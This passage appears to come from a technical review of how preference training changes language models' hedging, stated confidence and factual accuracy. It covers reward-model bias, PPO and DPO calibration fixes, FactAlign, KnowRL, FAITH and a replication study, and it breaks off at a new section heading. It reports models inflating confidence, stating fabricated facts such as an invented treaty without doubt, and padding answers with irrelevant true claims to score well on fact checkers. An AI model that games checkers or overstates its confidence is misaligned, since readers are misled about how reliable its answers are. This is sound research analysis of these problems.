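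DPO can still teach a graded tag if the winning tag is based on more than a single check. The tag could be computed from the model's accuracy on claims of the same type, as Lin and colleagues computed their labels. Every claim in the example, true or false, would then have a winning tag of 6, so the most likely winning tag would also be the honest one.

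## Observations: how preference data and reward models treat hedging

If a reward favours unhedged answers even slightly, preference training should remove hedges. Several research groups have checked whether real preference data and reward models have this bias, and whether models hedge less after training.

### What annotators chose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, first needed a way to find hedges in large amounts of text. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 prompts, most of which asked for some expression of certainty. They listed the expressions of certainty and uncertainty in the answers and wrote text-matching rules to detect them. After six rounds of checking by hand, the rules were right more than 90% of the time. The final list had 76 *strengtheners*, such as "I'm certain it's",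 and 105 *weakeners*, which are hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's"; an answer with neither is a plain statement.

They then ran the rules over four public preference datasets, including OpenAI's comparisons of web-based answers and of summaries, and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" dialogues. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so annotators did not favour claims of certainty. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

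The bias is small. Based on the two rates for weakeners, a text containing one was chosen about 47% of the time. Some of the bias may not be about hedging. Longer texts have more room for phrases of either kind, so if annotators rejected longer texts for some other reason, both kinds would appear more often in rejected texts, as they did. Hedged answers may also have been worse. A model that writes "I'm not sure" often doesn't know the answer, and an annotator may have rejected its response for what it lacked. Separating these explanations would require showing annotators the same answer with and without a hedge.

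### From a small dislike to a large penalty

OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, trained a reward model on these datasets. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each paired with an answer that stopped before naming the city, such as "I think it's". Across 183 such pairs, the mean score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners.

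Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.88 between plain openings and weakeners would mean that annotators pick the plain version 99.7% of the time. Their actual choices were far closer to even, probably because the reward model was trained on complete texts and an opening without an answer is unusual input. The test therefore shows the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to how much a hedge lowers the score of a full answer. It also cannot show whether the penalty is smaller when the claim is false, since the openings made no claim.

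Even the annotators' mild dislike could remove a lot of hedging, though. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, a reward disadvantage of *d* multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(−*d*/β). A win rate of 47% corresponds to *d* = ln(5.02/4.47), or about 0.12. Suppose the reference model hedges 20% of its answers:

| Reward disadvantage of a hedge | Hedges at β = 1 | Hedges at β = 0.1 | Hedges at β = 0.05 |
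|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12, from the annotators' choices | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| 5.88, from the test with answer openings | 0.07% | almost none | almost none |

Actual training does not reach the exact solution, so the real effect should be weaker. But the table shows that when β is small, a bias barely visible in the annotators' choices can still suppress most hedges. If hedging carries the same disadvantage on true and false claims, the bias suppresses hedges on both.

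The scores may also explain why some models overuse strengtheners that annotators never preferred. When a prompt asks for an expression of certainty, a plain statement no longer satisfies it. The model has to pick between a strengthener and a weakener, and the strengthener scores 2.67 points higher. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested behaved in roughly this way. Without a request for certainty or for reasoning, at most about 5% of answers contained any marker. Across the other prompts, 20% of answers contained strengtheners and 14% weakeners, and only 53% of the answers with strengtheners were correct. (In their separate user experiment, people relied on plain statements about as often as on strengthened ones.)

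### Before and after RLHF

The same researchers compared models from different stages of training. From OpenAI's GPT-3 family, they used davinci (base), text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). For LLaMA-2, they compared the base models with the chat versions. The base and instruction-tuned models wrote more weakeners than strengtheners. The RLHF models did the reverse, except for LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, which still used more weakeners in the main test.

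A reward gap would produce this pattern, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. LLaMA-2's chat models also went through supervised fine-tuning, which could account for part of their change. OpenAI's three models are separate releases and may differ in data as well as training method. No one varied the reward while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

### Stated confidence before and after PPO and DPO

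*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied verbalized confidence by asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each multiple-choice answer. This rating is easier to manipulate than a hedge because it is a number at the end of the answer. A Llama 3 model used a wide range of scores before PPO but gave mostly high scores after it. A Tulu 2 model showed the same change after DPO.

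To look for a cause, they tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They attached a random high score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a random low score (0 to 3) to another copy. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer carried the low score and the worse answer the high one, they picked the worse answer much more often than they did without scores. Since the copies differ only in the number, neither length nor quality can explain the preference. This experiment is stronger evidence of bias than the counts of hedges in chosen and rejected texts.

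Leng and colleagues then trained models themselves, which allows a cleaner test of what the bias does. The table gives the ECE for Llama3-8B when it answered directly, without writing out its reasoning:

| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
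| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE on four of the six tests, although Leng and colleagues describe it as making calibration worse. Rising accuracy explains most of this discrepancy. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 0.93 before PPO and 0.94 after. Confidence therefore rose, but less than accuracy did. With a second model, Mistral-7B, ordinary PPO raised the ECE on most tests, by less than 0.02.

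In ordinary PPO, none of the added prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had little chance to reward high ones. In the run shown in the third column of results, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for a score. The model trained this way got 10.5% of GSM8K answers right and had an ECE of 0.895. Those two figures add up to 1, so it must have written "10" after practically every answer. Both runs used the same starting model and reward model, so the reward model's effect on stated scores is a likely cause of the extra confidence.

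### Two ways to correct the reward

PPO-M changes the reward model before PPO begins. Its training data contain a chosen answer *y<sub>c</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>r</sub>* to each prompt, and each answer appears once with a random high score *h* and once with a random low score *l*. The added training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)\bigr]$$

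where *R* is the reward. A high score now earns more on a chosen answer and less on a rejected one. No one has to check any facts, but "chosen" means only that an answer was better than its rival. Both answers to a question about Anning's death could give the wrong year, and the better-written one would still teach the reward model to favour high confidence. Leng and colleagues reduced this sort of problem by dropping pairs with similar quality ratings where the datasets had such ratings.

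PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the text, obtains a reward *r̂* for the answer by itself, and compares that with a running average *r̄* of recent rewards. With the stated confidence *s* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward used in training is

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)\;=\;\bar r+2s\,(\hat r-\bar r)$$

The second form shows the incentive more clearly, because stating confidence works like betting that the answer is better than average. If the average reward is 1 and an answer's original reward is 3, a stated confidence of 0.9 gives a final reward of 4.6, and 0.1 gives 1.4. If the original reward is −1, the same confidences give −2.6 and 0.6. A model that states zero confidence always receives the average.

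Because this reward is linear in *s*, it is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer is expected to score above the average, even slightly, stating maximum confidence earns the most reward. Otherwise, stating zero does. PPO-M has a similar switch when the answer has an even chance of being the chosen one. Exactly optimising either reward would therefore push stated confidence towards the extremes, but the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this effect.

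Both remedies, PPO-M and PPO-C, lowered the ECE on all six tests compared with ordinary PPO. PPO-M differs from PPO with confidence prompts only in its reward model, so comparing the two isolates the effect of correcting that model. On CommonsenseQA, the correction reduced the ECE from 0.222 to 0.121. The remedies did little harm to general ability. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

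The remedies improved calibration more than discrimination. Leng and colleagues measured discrimination by the AUC, the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance level. On CommonsenseQA, the AUC was 0.58 for ordinary PPO, 0.56 for PPO-M and 0.58 for PPO-C. On SciQ, it fell from 0.65 with ordinary PPO to 0.61 with PPO-M and 0.59 with PPO-C, although it rose a little on GSM8K. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore came from stating lower confidence in general. Users of such a model would see fewer exaggerated confidence scores, but the scores would not be much more helpful for identifying wrong answers.

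CDPO, a DPO version of the first remedy, did better on this count. It adds PPO-M's two comparisons to the ordinary DPO loss and continues training an existing DPO model. For Mistral-7B with direct answers, it cut the ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.291 to 0.104 and raised the AUC on all six tests. Some of the benefit came from the extra data, since further DPO on the same pairs without confidence scores lowered the TruthfulQA ECE to 0.212. On SciQ, CDPO made the ECE slightly worse, from 0.085 to 0.097, though the AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.72.

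### Token probabilities: CATTO

A model also has a confidence that it never writes down, namely the probability it gives to the next token of its answer. Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, measured that probability for the label in multiple-choice and classification tasks, such as the letter "B". They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and then continued with DPO, with and without an extra loss of their own. The ECE values for training and testing on the same dataset were:

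| Dataset | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then DPO with CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.151 |
| SNLI | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| ANLI | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.225 |
| TLDR | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.260 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.233 |

Parikh and colleagues found that DPO made calibration worse on four of the five datasets, though three of the increases in ECE were below 0.005, and improved it on Reward Bench 2. Calibration worsened more when they trained on one dataset, MMLU, and tested on the others. On ANLI, for instance, ECE rose from 0.174 after SFT to 0.233 after DPO. They attribute this to the DPO loss constraining only ratios, which lets absolute probabilities drift.

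CATTO adds a term that depends on the absolute probabilities. For each token, let *c* be the probability of the model's top choice, *p*<sup>+</sup> the probability of the correct token and *p*<sup>−</sup> that of its strongest competitor. The loss averages the following quantity over the tokens:

$$\tilde z\,(1-c)+(1-\tilde z)\,c,\qquad \tilde z=\sigma(p^+-p^-)$$

Here *z̃* is a smooth stand-in for whether the top choice is correct. If the correct label has a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, *z̃* is 0.62 and the loss is 0.45. If a wrong label has 0.7 and the correct label 0.2, *z̃* is 0.38 and the loss rises to 0.55. Training applies this term to both the winning and losing answers, alongside the DPO loss.

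Parikh and colleagues prove that the exact version of this loss, with real correctness in place of *z̃*, is never smaller than the ECE, so lowering it also limits the ECE. But the exact version is the average distance between confidence and outcome, the improper loss from the theory section that rewards claims of certainty. Stating the honest probability doesn't minimize this loss, so something else must explain the improvement in the experiments. One possible source is the correct labels, which the term brings into training and the DPO loss alone doesn't use.

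Compared with plain DPO, CATTO lowered the ECE by 0.022 to 0.076 on the datasets in the table, and by 0.015 to 0.104 when training and test data differed. Accuracy never fell more than about 1.3 points below plain DPO's, and it rose most on SNLI, from 75.4% to 78.5%. The remaining errors of 0.15 to 0.26 are still large. On ANLI, SFT with label smoothing, an older technique that softens the training targets, had a lower ECE than CATTO (0.158 versus 0.225), but it raised the ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.422.

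### Words and probabilities can diverge

Zhou and colleagues count hedges, Leng and colleagues record stated numbers, and Parikh and colleagues measure token probabilities. A model could give the label "B" a probability of 0.6 and still write "I'm certain it's B". Training that corrects the 0.6 doesn't necessarily change the sentence the reader sees. Zhou and colleagues found a sign of this gap between probabilities and wording when they raised the sampling temperature, which flattens a model's token probabilities. Even at the maximum setting, the models still produced more strengtheners than weakeners.

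CATTO's results are therefore no evidence that a model will hedge better. They are stronger as evidence about cause, because the DPO model was trained from the same SFT model it was compared with. For confidence stated as a number, the runs by Leng and colleagues with different reward models come closest to a causal test. The evidence on verbal hedges is weaker because the datasets mix tasks and text lengths, and the models before and after RLHF differ in more than the reward. A bias against hedges probably contributes to unhedged wording, but we cannot tell from these audits how much.

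### What developers report about current models

Leng et al. and Parikh et al. trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the audit of hedges covered models from 2023 or earlier. Outsiders can't inspect the preference data behind today's largest models, so the evidence about those models comes mainly from behaviour specifications and system cards, the reports that developers publish with a model.

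OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" among the rules of the February 2025 version. That rule is a guideline, the type of default that context overrides most easily, whereas "Do not lie" is set at the stronger user level. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which also covers honesty and factuality. None of these sources shows whether the reward used in training favours hedged answers.

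OpenAI's published figures are mostly error rates. According to Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card reports that 0.8% of claims were incorrect, down from 1.5% for GPT-5.1, and that 5.8% of responses had at least one major error, down from 8.8%. The Verge's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT’s new default model hallucinates way less* (2026) covers a similar announcement about a later model, based on OpenAI's internal tests. Error rates can fall because a model gets more facts right, which is the aim of FactAlign. They can also fall because it omits doubtful claims or hedges them, and hedging is the aim of LoGU. Readers can't tell which happened unless the rate of hedging or abstention is also reported.

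According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's system card for *Claude Mythos Preview* counts calibration as part of honesty, including not guessing when confidence is low, and describes honesty as a core training objective. The summary also says the model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty.

Later models are not always more cautious than earlier ones. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, the model added slightly more incorrect answers than correct ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved markedly on hallucination compared with Sonnet 4.6. Neither statement identifies which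 stage of training caused the change.

Google has disclosed less about hallucination rates than OpenAI and Anthropic, at least for some models (Werth, *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*). A Google spokesperson told Mashable that improving factuality is an ongoing scientific effort. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has since listed newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card the company updated in October 2026.

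A test of an earlier Google model shows why error rates and abstention should be considered together. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports that Gemini 3 Flash had a "hallucination rate" of 91% on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing group Artificial Analysis. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always guessed when it didn't know the answer, yet it still tested as the most accurate model.

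## Experiments on factual accuracy: FactAlign and an attempt to reproduce it

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) trained small language models to put more correct facts into long answers. A program checked the claims in each answer against Wikipedia, and training made the model more likely to write text that passed and less likely to write text that failed.

FactAlign does not train models to hedge. Its labels record only whether Wikipedia supports a claim, so training does not reward a model for marking a wrong date as doubtful. Huang and Chen acknowledge that their trained models still make false claims, and they describe a calibration method as complementary to their own.

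### Checking claims against a source

The fact check follows the method in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which split model-written biographies into atomic claims and counted the share that a chosen source supports. Human annotators found support in Wikipedia for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. The share fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version, which estimated the human score with an error below 2%.

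FactAlign's checker is automatic too, and works in four steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo splits each sentence into atomic claims and rewrites them to make sense alone, so that "She died in 1847" becomes "Mary Anning died in 1847".
2. The same model writes a search query for each claim.
3. A search program finds the three closest passages in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021. A second query can follow if the first finds too little.
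4. GPT-3.5-Turbo reads the passages and rules the claim "Supported" or "Not Supported".

The rewriting step comes from SAFE, a checker by Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind that uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

A claim judged "Not Supported" may still be true. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people compare 320 claims with web search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8% and left the rest undecided. Their own checker, also called VeriScore, skips opinions, advice and other text that can't be verified. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure. The checker is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), an average answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, and checking it takes about 60 calls to models and search engines, or 100 seconds.

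### F1@K and the preference for long answers

Precision, the share of claims with support, is easy to exploit. A model could write one safe sentence about Anning and score 100%. FactAlign therefore uses F1@K, a measure from the SAFE work that also asks for a certain amount of information. If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* of them have support, then

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\Bigl(1,\frac{S}{K}\Bigr),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

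where *P* is precision, *R<sub>K</sub>* is recall, and *K* is the number of supported claims that a reader supposedly wants. (Huang and Chen's printed formula for recall counts all claims, but their published scores fit the version with supported claims only.)

They set *K* to 100 and label an answer good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. This rule strongly favours longer answers. An answer with 60 claims, all correct, has a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of exactly 0.75, so it counts as bad. An answer with 165 claims, 65 of them unsupported, has an F1 of 0.755 and counts as good. The Anning biography, with seven correct claims out of nine, would score 0.13.

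### KTO: learning from single labels

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, whereas a fact check gives a verdict on one text at a time. Huang and Chen therefore use *Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. It needs only a label, good or bad, for each answer. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With *s*(*y*) again the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, the loss is the average of λ − *v*, where

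$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(s(y)-z_0)\bigr)&\text{if the answer is good}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(z_0-s(y))\bigr)&\text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

The λ in the loss is λ<sub>D</sub> for good examples and λ<sub>U</sub> for bad ones, and these weights set how much each kind counts. The reference point *z*<sub>0</sub> estimates how far the whole model has moved from the reference model. To save computation, KTO matches prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch and averages *s* over these mismatched pairs. If training only made all answers of a certain style more likely, *z*<sub>0</sub> would rise too and the loss would hardly improve.

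If β = 0.1, both weights are 1 and *z*<sub>0</sub> is zero, a good answer starts with a loss of 0.5. Making it 7.4 times as likely (*s* = 2) lowers the loss to 0.45. The curve flattens far from the reference point, so KTO mostly ignores examples whose likelihood has already risen or fallen a lot. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful when some labels are wrong, as some will be with an automatic fact check, but the model may also fail to learn from hard examples with correct labels. In their tests on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO. *MR-Align* (2025) later built on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

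### The sentence-level loss

FactAlign's main addition is *fKTO*, which applies the KTO loss to individual sentences. For each sentence, the original prompt and all earlier sentences serve as the prompt, and the sentence itself serves as the answer. A sentence counts as good only if every claim in it is supported (a threshold of 1.0). DPO would be awkward here because it needs two alternative sentences that follow the same text. The full loss is the answer-level KTO loss plus twice the sentence-level loss.

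One can work out what the sentence labels teach. Let *q* be the chance that a sentence of some kind passes the check, and let both weights be 1. With *u* = β(*s* − *z*<sub>0</sub>), the average of *v* is

$$q\,\sigma(u)+(1-q)\,\sigma(-u)\;=\;(1-q)+(2q-1)\,\sigma(u)$$

If the reference point stays fixed, training therefore makes a sentence more likely when *q* is above one half and less likely when *q* is below it. DPO learns a similar switch from hedged and flat claims, but here the switch determines whether the model writes the sentence at all.

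The passing mark is harder to meet for sentences with many claims. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 claims per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies. If the claims in such a sentence are independent and equally likely to be supported, each needs about an 85% chance of support for the sentence to pass half the time. A model can learn to drop a doubtful claim, put it in its own sentence or write something vaguer. The labels were not designed to reward adding "possibly".

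### Three rounds of fresh answers

Huang and Chen first applied supervised fine-tuning to Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They then ran three rounds of training. In each round, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 30 new questions on each of 38 topics, sampled the latest model's answers, checked them and trained for one pass over the data. New answers matter because labels on old ones describe what an earlier version of the model would have written. Each round also included UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, to keep the model helpful.

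The test questions ask about specific objects, such as a treaty or a company, and request as much detail as possible. Huang and Chen also trained two models that their developers had already aligned, Microsoft's Phi3-Mini and Meta's LLaMA3-8B. The last two columns follow from the published precision and claim counts:

| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
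| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | 61.7 | 77.4% | 66.8 | 52 | 15 |
| with FactAlign | 86.5 | 79.6% | 135.1 | 108 | 28 |
| Phi3-Mini | 66.9 | 74.4% | 81.5 | 61 | 21 |
| with FactAlign | 82.3 | 78.3% | 106.7 | 84 | 23 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80.0 | 71.9% | 121.5 | 87 | 34 |
| with FactAlign | 87.3 | 78.5% | 132.6 | 104 | 29 |

F1@100 rose for all three models. Their scores on MT-Bench, the conversation benchmark, also rose, but only Gemma-2B's rose by much (from 4.41 to 5.70).

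Gemma-2B's higher score came mostly from length. The trained model wrote twice as many claims at nearly the same precision, so the number of unsupported claims per answer rose from about 15 to about 28. Someone who wants as much information as possible may accept this, because about 82% of the additional claims have support, a higher rate than before training. But readers now have more unsupported claims to find, and the wording doesn't show which ones they are. LLaMA3-8B already wrote long answers, so it had less to gain from adding claims. Its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to about 29 per answer, which is the kind of result training for accuracy should produce.

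In an example that Huang and Chen print, Gemma-2B with FactAlign was asked about the Hague Conventions and listed six treaties, including a 1998 convention on the rights of "Visigothic Migrants". No such treaty exists, and the Visigoths were a people of late antiquity, but the model listed it with no more doubt than the real conventions. The answer has 65 claims and an F1@100 of 78.9, about the highest score possible with 65 claims, so the checker must have accepted nearly all of them. The automatic check can therefore err in both directions, and training on its verdicts can reward invented claims.

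### Which parts of FactAlign matter

Huang and Chen removed parts of the method one at a time, using Gemma-2B. All versions below the second row had only one round of training:

| Version | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| Full method, three rounds | 86.5 | 79.6% |
| One round | 77.1 | 78.4% |
| One round without the sentence-level loss | 73.1 | 73.3% |
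| One round without the fact-checked data | 68.9 | 69.9% |
| One round without the general data | 61.3 | 65.7% |

The sentence-level loss protects precision. Without it, a round of training made the answers longer and lowered precision by four points. The general data were also essential, because without them the model overfitted and often repeated itself. But training on the general data alone raised F1@100 by seven points and lowered precision by more than seven, so ordinary preference training made the answers fuller and less accurate.

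*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in a much larger model, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO for following instructions raised the number of correct facts per biography from 21.1 to 24.6 and the number of wrong ones from 26.8 to 35.0. The paper attributes part of the problem to training a model on facts it does not know. In a pilot study, the researchers used DPO to make the 7-billion-parameter version prefer biographies written with a search tool over its own. The search-assisted biographies were more accurate, but the trained model made 34.9 errors per biography, against 22.0 for the original model. It had apparently learned to write in as much detail as those biographies without knowing the facts.

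Their method, FLAME, therefore takes the training answers to factual questions from the model itself and adds DPO pairs ranked by a fact check. The trained model's biographies averaged 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong facts. FLAME does not teach hedging either. The trained model tended to give less detail about obscure people, so it avoided some errors by saying less.

### Repeating the experiments

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the published results of five factuality methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO. They did not fully reproduce any of the results.

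Amatya and colleagues ran two tests of FactAlign. The first used Huang and Chen's released LLaMA3-8B model, which had been trained with FactAlign. On 190 questions, its F1@100 was 2.68 points higher than the original model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 4.15. The published gain was 7.3 points, but Amatya and colleagues used a newer version of the question set, which shifts all scores. Both models wrote about 46 claims per answer, but the trained model made fewer unsupported claims (12.0 versus 14.7) and more supported ones (32.4 versus 30.5). Length therefore cannot explain the gain, which is the best evidence that FactAlign can make answers more accurate.

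In the second test, they trained Gemma-2B themselves for three rounds, and its score fell by 2.64 points, whereas Huang and Chen had reported a gain of 24.8. The two results are not comparable because the new run left out the general preference data. Huang and Chen's own run without those data also ended 0.4 points below its starting point. The failed retraining therefore confirms that the method depends on the general data, but it does not show whether the full recipe would work again.

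### KnowRL and the two-thirds threshold

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, train reasoning models with GRPO to say "I don't know" when they lack the answer. The reward gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for abstaining. Two further terms reward the right output format and reasoning steps that a knowledge base supports. Leaving those aside, a model that is right with probability *p* earns on average

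$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

by answering. This beats the +1 for abstaining only if *p* is above two-thirds. The rule is the familiar abstention threshold with *t* = 2/3, since a wrong answer costs 2 points relative to abstaining and a correct one gains 1.

Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 questions from SimpleQA. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The number of correct answers stayed at five, so the drop of about 60 wrong answers came from abstaining more, not from added knowledge. When the researchers changed the reward for abstaining to −1, so that guessing could never score worse than abstaining, wrong answers went back up to 78.7%.

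Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. The published measure, accuracy on the questions that a model attempts, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, much as Ren and colleagues had reported. But the original model attempted 449 questions and got 9 right, while the trained model attempted 35 and got 2 right. At the original success rate, 35 attempts would yield 0.7 correct answers on average, so getting two right could easily be luck. There is therefore little evidence that the model learned which questions to attempt. It gave about 400 fewer wrong answers, but the reward favors near-total abstention when a model can answer so few questions correctly.

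A reward determines which behaviour would be best, but the training settings strongly affected which behaviour the model learned. With the same reward, the model ended up abstaining 97% to 100% of the time in four runs that used the released learning rate or skipped an initial round of supervised fine-tuning. It abstained 0.2% of the time in a run that included that round and used the learning rate given in the paper.

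### FAITH

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train a model on prompts that describe its uncertainty in words. To write these descriptions, the researchers sample six answers to each question and classify the model's state of knowledge. The model "has knowledge" if at least one answer is correct, and it is "honest" if all six mean the same thing. A separate model later revises the answers using Wikipedia. On questions where Llama3-8B was classified as having knowledge, the full system answered 74.3% correctly, three points above the best competing method.

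The uncertainty goes into the prompt, so the reader never sees it. The reward also does little to encourage abstention. In the published formula, a correct answer earns 1 point, and every answer to a question receives the same bonus or penalty, which depends only on the question's state. Abstaining therefore earns no more than a wrong guess.

This fits what Amatya and colleagues saw when they retrained FAITH without the final revision step. The model almost never abstained, although their classifier labeled 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the dataset, as outside the model's knowledge. The model also learned to give extremely short answers, because the supervised examples were short quiz answers. When asked for biographies, the original model wrote 274 words on average and the trained one wrote three.

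### All five methods on the same benchmark

To compare the methods directly, Amatya and colleagues applied each of them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 490 biographies, with VeriScore as the checker for the biographies:

| Method | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: abstained | SimpleQA: correct if attempted | Biographies: claims | Biographies: precision |
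|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 21.5% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 17.1% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 18.0% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

("Untrained" means without any of the five methods, as Meta had already trained this model to follow instructions.)

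No method gave a substantial gain. FAITH has the highest precision on biographies only because it averaged less than one claim per answer. FLAME's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5% because it attempted fewer of them, and it got 32 right instead of 34. FactGRPO and FAITH answered a few more SimpleQA questions correctly by guessing far more often. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about 18 and 25 points respectively.

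### Padding with true claims

Fact checkers such as VeriScore give credit for any supported claim, even if it doesn't answer the question. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in roughly two-fifths of the biographies from every method that produces long answers. When they stopped counting these claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other factual questions. The untrained model's precision fell about as much, so these training methods did not cause the irrelevant claims.

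Rewards for factual accuracy can encourage padding. FactGRPO, a method by Chen and colleagues, bases its reward mainly on *S*/(1 + *T*), which rises as a model adds safe claims on any subject. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model trained this way wrote that it was not sure it had any information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. The factual part of the reward was 0.93 out of 1. That credit came from the general claims about garden design, although the admission of ignorance was the most useful sentence in the answer. A separate reward term for relevance was too small to change this behaviour much.

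### How far the replication reaches

The measurements are noisy enough that real gains in accuracy could be hard to see. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that write long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Changing *K* moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Two of the researchers also judged 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Many claims marked "unsupported" in such studies probably have support somewhere.

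For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues also trained the methods less extensively than the original work did. They trained small add-on sets of weights called adapters instead of the whole model, often with smaller budgets, and FactGRPO got about a tenth of its published training steps. They trained each method only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. FLAME was at a particular disadvantage. Its central idea is that a model should learn from its own answers, but its supervised examples in the benchmark came from Llama-2 70B and human writers. The benchmark is good evidence that these methods do not transfer easily to a new model on a modest budget, but weaker evidence about what they can do at full scale.

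Amatya and colleagues did not test LoGU. All five methods they chose are meant to increase correct answers or abstention, so their results don't show whether preference training can teach a model to hedge the claims it keeps in its answers.

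## Experiments on hedging claim by claim: LoGU

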